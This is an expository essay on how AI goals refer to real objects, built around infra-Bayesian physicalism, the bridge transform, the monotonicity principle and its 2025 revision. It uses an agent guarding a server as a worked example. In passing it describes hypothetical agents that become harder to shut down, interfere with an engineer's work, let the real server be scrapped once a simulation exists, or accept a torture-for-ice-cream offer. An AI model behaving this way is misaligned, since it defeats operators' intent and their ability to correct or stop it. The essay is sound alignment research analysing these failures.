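*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) states the difficulty in terms of world models. People mostly care about latent variables in their models, which are things they infer and don't observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They want the stranger to be happy even if they will never find out, and they don't just want to believe that she is. But a latent variable is part of one agent's model. Wentworth asks which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to it, and what "correspond" means.

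Sometimes a goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* describes a case closer to machine A, in which a man with no sister tells a system to find his sister. Even when the thing exists, an AI trying to help may predict poorly if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the variable the person cares about may not be defined there.

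The causal theory of names suggests that a variable in the agent's model corresponds to the operator's "machine A" if it represents the object at the start of the causal chain behind her use of the name. The two models can differ in almost every other way. For example, she may think of the machine as a metal box, while the agent thinks of it as a pattern of bits. But the name doesn't specify what "intact" means, so the agent still needs to know how many parts staff can replace before the machine no longer counts as intact.

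Wentworth gives "tree" as an example of a concept that does point to something, in this case a pattern that occurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Program P is also such a pattern, and an agent can still recognise it after merging all the machines that run it into one computation in its model. A name for one machine requires more than a recognisable pattern, because it depends on a chain of particular events, such as someone putting a hand on the machine's case in one hall and the machine being moved between racks in June. An agent whose model contains only "P runs once" could still have the video and the words "machine A" in its memory, but its model would contain no individual server to connect them to.

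## What if only computations can have value?

An agent that values only computations can have a full physical description of machines A and B and still not care which one survives. Kosoy and Appel describe such agents in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The agents' loss, the reverse of a utility, depends only on what programs output and on which programs the physical world realises. Anyone who wants such an agent to protect a server has to restate the goal in terms of computations.

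### What the agent believes and values

Suppose P's input is the usage record that will arrive tomorrow, and P only answers whether the customer owes more than £100. The theory then needs four things:

1. A computational universe is a list of what every program outputs. If R is the set of programs and Σ the set of possible outputs, the set of all such lists is Γ = Σᴿ. With one program and two answers, Γ = {no, yes}.
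2. Φ is the set of possible physical histories. Each hypothesis about the world has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can use quantum fields and another can use servers. Here, a history records what the two machines' screens show tomorrow.
3. α is the set of computational universes that fit everything that physically happens. If α = {yes}, the physical world settles P's answer, so it realises P. If α = {no, yes}, nothing in the world depends on the answer, and P is unrealised.
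4. The loss function L(y, α) depends on the correct computational universe y and on α. It doesn't depend on Φ.

Some programs never finish. The theory gives them an output anyway, which does no harm because no evidence could ever contradict it.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, such as "if the answer is yes, B's screen will show yes". The agent also needs a way to have no opinion about P's answer, so Kosoy and Appel use Knightian uncertainty, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Here the set includes every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1. The agent judges each plan by its highest expected loss across the set.

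In a reply to a reader of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy says the theory's solution to ontology identification is the assertion that computations and the facts about which of them are realised are the correct ontology. She doesn't present the changing Φ as the solution. A goal stated in terms of computations never needs translating when physics changes, while a goal stated in other terms, such as U = a, needs translating once, at the start.

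### The bridge transform

The agent uses a procedure called the bridge transform to work out which programs the world runs. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explains it by comparing two cases for a program P, one where its answer is no and one where it is yes. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, it runs P. If it would look the same, the agent can't be sure that anything runs P. If the two cases partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the world runs P.

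Suppose machine A is gone and B has a 30 per cent chance of finishing tomorrow's run:

| B's screen tomorrow | Probability if P's answer is no | Probability if P's answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "No" | 0.3 | 0 |
| "Yes" | 0 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, which here is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that P is unrealised is at most 1 minus this distance, or 0.7.

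The general definition takes a hypothesis Θ, which is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x) of a computational universe and a physical history. (Strictly, the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than 1.) The bridge transform Br(Θ) is a set of distributions over triples (y, α, x). A distribution ω belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. ω gives positive probability only to triples in which y is a member of α.
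2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

In symbols, the second condition is pr χ (s × id)∗ ω ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ. Here (s × id)∗ does the replacing, χ does the deleting, and pr drops α. The condition expresses the idea that we could freely change the answers to mathematical questions, as long as nothing in the physical world contradicts the change.

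To derive the figure of 0.7, suppose the correct answer is no, and let u(x) be the part of screen x's probability in which P is unrealised. Choose the function s that turns every answer into yes. The triples with α = {no} drop out because "yes" isn't in α. The triples with α = {no, yes} remain, now pairing the answer yes with screen x. For the result to belong to Θ, u(x) can't exceed the probability x has if the answer is yes. So u(x) is at most the smaller of the two numbers in x's row of the table, and the sum of u(x) over all screens is at most 0.7 + 0 + 0 = 0.7.

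This also shows why the agent needs Knightian uncertainty. If it gave each answer a probability of exactly 1/2, turning "no" into "yes" would push the probability of "yes" above 1/2, and the result would no longer belong to Θ. The only way to meet the condition would be to have no unrealised cases. Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the transform degenerates this way, and more or less every program is always running.

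The 0.7 is only an upper limit, because u(x) can also be smaller, or zero. The agent can therefore never rule out that the world realises P. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the intuition that someone could always extend the physical model to include another run, so it studies only the highest probability that an observation is *un*realised. This probability is close to 1 for observations that are very unlikely under standard quantum mechanics and close to 0 for very likely ones, though the two theories don't agree exactly. That is some evidence that the transform gives sensible answers in a hard case. The paper also expresses doubt that allowing every function s is fully principled.

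The transform reasonably implies that Putnam's rock doesn't realise P, because the rock would look the same whatever P's answer was. But this result depends on what the agent believes. If the agent is already certain that P's answer is yes, then α can't include "no", and the transform counts P as realised. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes realisation subjective, and reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once the agent knows the answer, the world encodes it. They suggest that other agents could agree on this, but leave the proof to future work.

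### What happens if machine A is destroyed?

For the repair agent, suppose first that each machine either certainly finishes tomorrow's run or certainly doesn't:

| Machines that finish | Screens of A and B if the answer is no | Screens of A and B if the answer is yes | Distance | Highest probability that P is unrealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no, no | yes, yes | 1 | 0 |
| A only | no, blank | yes, blank | 1 | 0 |
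| B only | blank, no | blank, yes | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | blank, blank | blank, blank | 0 | 1 |

Let the loss be 1 if P is unrealised and 0 if it is realised. The last column is then the worst-case loss, 1 − max(a, b). If somebody destroys A while B still runs P, the loss stays at 0.

Choosing different numbers for L wouldn't help. In the first three rows, α contains only the correct answer, so L(y, α) has the same arguments and must give the same result. The agent still knows which screen is blank, because its hypothesis includes both screens, but no loss function that depends only on P can use this information. This restriction is the exact condition for merging, applied to values instead of the world model. The goal max(a, b) meets it, but U = a does not.

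The agent has a reason to keep a backup, but it doesn't matter to the agent which machine is the backup. If each machine independently has a 30 per cent chance of finishing, the chance that neither finishes is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, compared with a 0.7 chance of failure with one machine.

Even the goal of keeping P running changes slightly. A physical history covers all times, so a run that finished on Monday still counts as realised even if someone destroys both machines on Tuesday. To make the agent care about continued service, its designers would need a loss that covers P on every future usage record. An accountant who worked out tomorrow's answer on paper would also satisfy the agent, since the pencil marks would depend on the answer.

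### Why not value the server directly?

The obvious alternative is to give each hypothesis a map from its physical histories to the objects the agent values. For example, a hypothesis about quantum fields would come with a rule for finding machine A among them. Kosoy and Appel reject this because such a map is a kind of bridge rule, a rule that connects the basic terms of physics with the terms an agent uses. They give two main reasons.

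One concerns strange laws of physics. Their agents are supposed to prefer simple hypotheses, and under a simplicity prior each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. A law such as "if all paperclips are red, the fine-structure constant doubles" would normally be extremely improbable, because describing a paperclip in terms of fundamental physics takes so many bits. But if the hypothesis already defines paperclips because the agent's values refer to them, adding the strange law takes very few extra bits.

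Suppose the definition of machine A takes 10,000 bits, and a law that the speed of light doubles when A first breaks takes 20 more. An agent whose hypotheses already include the definition gives this law a probability of about one in a million, instead of one in 2¹⁰⁰²⁰. That is far too high, but it would hardly affect a repair agent whose utility is always between 0 and 1. Engineers could also give the agent a fixed theory of physics. The objection is stronger for an agent that has to learn all its physics.

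The other reason is that someone could exploit the map. Kosoy and Appel imagine beings in another possible universe who arrange its simplest physical variables to encode a picture of the things our agent values. The map from that universe to the valued objects would then be very short, so the simplicity prior would favour the hypothesis that the agent lives there. By changing the picture, these beings could influence what the agent does in our world. Kosoy and Appel admit that their own agents could still be attacked this way, but they think the hostile hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly likely. The attack also poses little risk to an agent that repairs servers inside a model its engineers chose.

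Kosoy and Appel still need a definition of the valued object. They move it from the hypotheses into the loss function, where designers write it once and no hypothesis can build on it without becoming more complex. But a definition that has to work for every possible physics can't refer to the server that one particular physics describes. It can only specify a computation, so anything that realises that computation satisfies the definition.

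Kosoy accepts this consequence in the AXRP interview, where she says "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan asks about a quantum world that contains a simulation of a classical world, and a classical world that contains a simulation of a quantum world. Kosoy agrees that her agents' loss functions can't really distinguish the two. She says some people may find this liberating because it removes the puzzle of what makes a thing real rather than simulated. But operators who want a particular server kept intact do care whether it is real or simulated.

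The approach may help with AI alignment by making it easier to transfer a person's values to a machine, because every physicalist agent's loss function takes the same kind of input, whatever sensors and motors the agent has. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes a proposed method, Physicalist Superimitation, that builds on the theory and aims to make an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them. If the user wants her own wedding ring back, the method would have to express that wish as a loss on computations.

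### Gliders and diamonds

Kosoy and Appel restate physical goals by using simulations of physics, and they work out the details for Conway's Game of Life. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Suppose an agent wants gliders to exist. The theory computes its loss as follows:

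1. For each number of steps t, take the program that works out a cell's state t steps later from the cells around it. For t = 4, this means a block of 9 × 9 cells.
2. Consider every finite piece of a possible Life history. A piece specifies some cells at some times, and it must also include all the earlier cells that affect them.
3. Keep a piece only if the world realises the programs that connect its earlier cells to its later ones, and the outputs match the states in the piece.
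4. Score each remaining piece by the worst way of filling in the rest of the history. The loss is the best of these scores.

In symbols, the loss is min over (C, h) of max over g of L(g). Here C is the set of cells and times in a piece, h gives their states, and g is any complete history that agrees with h on C.

If the agent wants there to be a glider at step 4, a laptop that runs one for four steps is enough. Moving pebbles on a board according to the rules would work just as well. A second laptop running the same glider would add nothing, since the set of realised programs would be the same.

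Oddly, under this definition one realised run is enough for an agent that wants two gliders, or any larger number. The programs in step 1 use the states of nearby cells but not their coordinates, so the same run can fill two parts of a history that are far apart. The resulting piece contains two gliders and passes the test in step 3. This result fits Kosoy's view that there is no such thing as the number of copies, but it means that a goal like a + b can't be restated just by counting objects in a Life history.

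A diamond maximiser works in a similar way, with a theory of physics instead of the rules of Life. Its designers choose a theory in which they can define diamond, and the agent wants the world to realise simulations of that physics with plenty of diamond in them. The theory could describe diamond by its everyday properties or by its molecular structure. These definitions may pick out the same substance in our universe but different substances in others, as with the water on Twin Earth. Kosoy and Appel say that neither definition is the right choice and that the designers have to pick one.

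Valuing only computations solves the diamond maximiser's original problem, which was that its definition of diamond stopped applying when basic carbon atoms turned out not to exist. A simulation of classical carbon atoms is still a well-defined program in a quantum universe. But the agent may now be satisfied by the simulation, which would probably disappoint people who wanted physical diamonds.

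### Can the program describe machine A?

The same method can restate "machine A is intact at the end of the year". Let Q be a program that simulates the data centre. (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different states of the simulated data centre, so Q can distinguish them, even though P gives the same answer in both. A loss that depends on Q can therefore treat A and B differently, which no loss that depends only on P can do.

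Making the goal about a program doesn't make the designers' decisions any easier. They would still need a theory of physics detailed enough to contain servers, leaks and worn-out fans. They would need a rule for finding A in a simulated history, perhaps by following the case that the operator touched. They would also need a test for "intact", which again means choosing among the hardware, the slot, the role and the run of P.

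Requiring a piece of history to include everything that affects its later parts is also demanding. If the simulation starts on Monday and has to show A intact on Friday, it must cover every place from which light could reach A in those four days. This region is a sphere with a radius of about 104 billion kilometres, more than twenty times the distance to Neptune. A cruder theory in which influences travel more slowly would require a smaller region but would be less accurate.

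Chance is another difficulty, because any theory of physics that engineers could write down would treat the failure of a disk as partly random. Kosoy and Appel don't know how to apply their method to such a theory, and leave this as an open problem. If a theory just leaves some events undetermined, they can treat those events as Knightian uncertainty, but then the agent wouldn't learn from the theory that one disk is more likely to fail than another.

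Suppose somebody solved all of this. The restated goal would still differ from the operators' goal in some cases. In the table, 1 means that the goal is achieved:

| What happens by the end of the year | Operators' goal: a | Restated goal |
|---|---|---|
| A survives | 1 | 1 |
| Staff scrap A and keep B | 0 | 0 |
| Staff scrap A, and a computer simulates the data centre with A intact | 0 | 1 |
| Staff scrap A, and an exact duplicate of the data centre keeps its own A | 0 | 1 |
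| A survives here and in an exact duplicate | 1 | 1 |

The second row improves on the goal of keeping P running, because B no longer counts as a substitute for A. But the agent now treats all data centres that realise the same history as one, just as it treated A and B as one when its loss depended only on P. A second identical world therefore adds nothing while the real A survives, and it makes the real A dispensable if the agent is certain that the second world exists.

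It also doesn't matter where a simulation runs. If the agent's own planning software simulates the data centre in full detail, with A intact until the end of the year, the computation the agent wanted has been carried out. The agent could then let the staff scrap A. A rough plan wouldn't be enough, because the agent can predict that A will probably survive without calculating the exact history.

Designers could make this harder by demanding more context. If Q had to include the computer that runs the simulation, then a history in which the real A survives and the simulated one breaks would differ from a history in which the reverse happens. A still larger simulation could realise the larger program too, but in practice, a program that covered the whole sphere out to 104 billion kilometres would take so many resources to simulate that replacing A's fan would always take fewer. The real server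 would then be safe only because the simulation needs so many resources, and a more efficient way to realise Q would remove that protection.

Kosoy and Appel briefly mention another possibility, a loss function that counts only copies in "baseline reality", but they raise it for a different problem and don't construct one. Such a function would be just what machine A's operators need. However, it would have to identify baseline reality using only facts about computations, and Filan's two worlds show how hard that is.

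### Why more computation can't be worse

The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, which limits the goals an agent can have. Suppose a harmful program M might be running on machine B, and the agent's operators want to stop it. They set the agent's loss to 1 if the world realises M and 0 if it doesn't. The agent judges every plan by its worst case, in which M is running somewhere. The worst-case loss is therefore 1 whether or not the agent shuts B down, so it has no reason to act.

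The general result, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that realising more computations can never increase the loss. An agent whose loss function breaks this rule acts as though it had a different loss function that obeys the rule. In Kosoy's example, an agent cares only about the experiences of seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It must rank having neither experience as worst and having both as best, but it can prefer either room to the other.

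The principle allows the restated goal about machine A, because the agent wants the world to realise a certain history. More strangely, it also implies that destroying the whole universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however much its inhabitants suffer. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm. Kosoy and Appel point out that this would make such an agent harder to shut down.

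All this is based on the idea that any description of the world might be incomplete. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy says there might be something smaller than quantum fields that encodes a great many suffering people. An agent that allows for unlimited further detail can't be certain that a program isn't running. Kosoy and Appel want their agents to allow for this because the transform then ensures that when an agent adopts a more detailed model of the same world, its beliefs about which computations are realised become more precise without contradicting its earlier beliefs.

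David Matolcsi illustrates the objection in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* with an agent that is offered an ice cream for a child if it creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it assumes that the insides of quarks already contain huge numbers of copies of this person being tortured in the same way. One more copy then makes almost no difference. The agent doesn't assume there are hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because those would be good, so it accepts the offer.

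This argument works only if each extra copy matters less than the one before. Suppose the badness of n identical tortures is the square root of n. The first torture adds 1, but if a million hidden copies already exist, the next adds only about 0.0005. If badness were proportional to n, every torture would add 1, and the agent would refuse. Matolcsi finds it natural that copies add little, partly because of the computer that checks every step twice, and concludes that the mistake is always assuming the worst. An ordinary agent might also believe in a vast universe full of copies, but it would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream.

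Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Her theory makes this assumption because of how it behaves when models become more detailed. She conjectures that this behaviour is important for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary. Her conjecture is a good enough reason to study the theory, but not to build an agent that would accept the offer.

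Kosoy and Appel had themselves called the principle odd and suggested several responses. People may have preferences that break it because they aren't perfect physicalists. The mathematics may be wrong. An agent may never be sure that death is the end, in which case an apparent preference for death is really a hope for something after it. Or perhaps we should accept the principle. They also argued that an AI with a monotone version of its user's values would probably do nearly what the user wanted. It might choose a terrible future over the destruction of everything, but if those were the only options, something would already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, but it would usually have no incentive to do so. The ice cream offer, however, gives the agent an incentive to create something bad, and the agent accepts it.

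### The 2025 revision

In 2025, Marcus Ogren and Kosoy published a version of the theory without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that Kosoy had developed. They replace the original bridge transform, which they call liberal, with a conservative one, in which, roughly, a program doesn't run unless there is a reason why it must. The conservative transform starts from the liberal one and keeps only the results in which the world realises as little as the hypothesis permits. It then adds whatever the functions s produce from these results, and mixtures of them, to keep the beliefs consistent.

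When B has a 30 per cent chance of finishing its run, the two versions give different answers:

| | Liberal transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability that P is unrealised | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Highest probability that P is realised | 1 | 0.3 |

The agent can now want a program not to run. If M has a 30 per cent chance of running on B and no chance of running anywhere else, shutting B down reduces the worst-case loss from 0.3 to 0. The agent would also have a reason to refuse the ice cream, since it no longer has to assume that the torture is already happening inside quarks.

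The revision gives up some of the neat behaviour the original was designed to have. Under the liberal transform, learning something can only remove possibilities, but under the conservative transform it can also add them. For example, suppose a world has one possible physical state and one program, whose output is 1 or 2. Under the conservative transform, an agent with no idea what the output is concludes that the program is unrealised, since nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is realised, a possibility it had previously excluded.

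Kosoy and Appel considered a similar shortcut in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. It is still unclear whether it does, because the framework lacks a theory of learning, which Ogren and Kosoy describe as its biggest gap. Kosoy also thinks part of the old principle still holds, in that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

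For machine A, the revision mainly gives the designers more loss functions to choose from. Instead of judging the world by the best history it realises, they could set the loss at 1 if it realises *any* history in which A breaks. Simulating an intact A would then not make up for the real one breaking. But if an engineer simulated a leak that breaks A in full detail to learn how to prevent one, the agent would count that as a failure too, and it might interfere with her work. Once she had run the simulation, the agent would gain nothing by protecting the real server.

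Both rules fail for the same reason. Suppose one copy of A survives and the other breaks, and one of the two is simulated. A loss that depends only on Q receives the same pair of histories whichever copy is real. The conservative transform changes the agent's beliefs about which computations are realised, but it doesn't add any information to L(y, α) about where they are realised.
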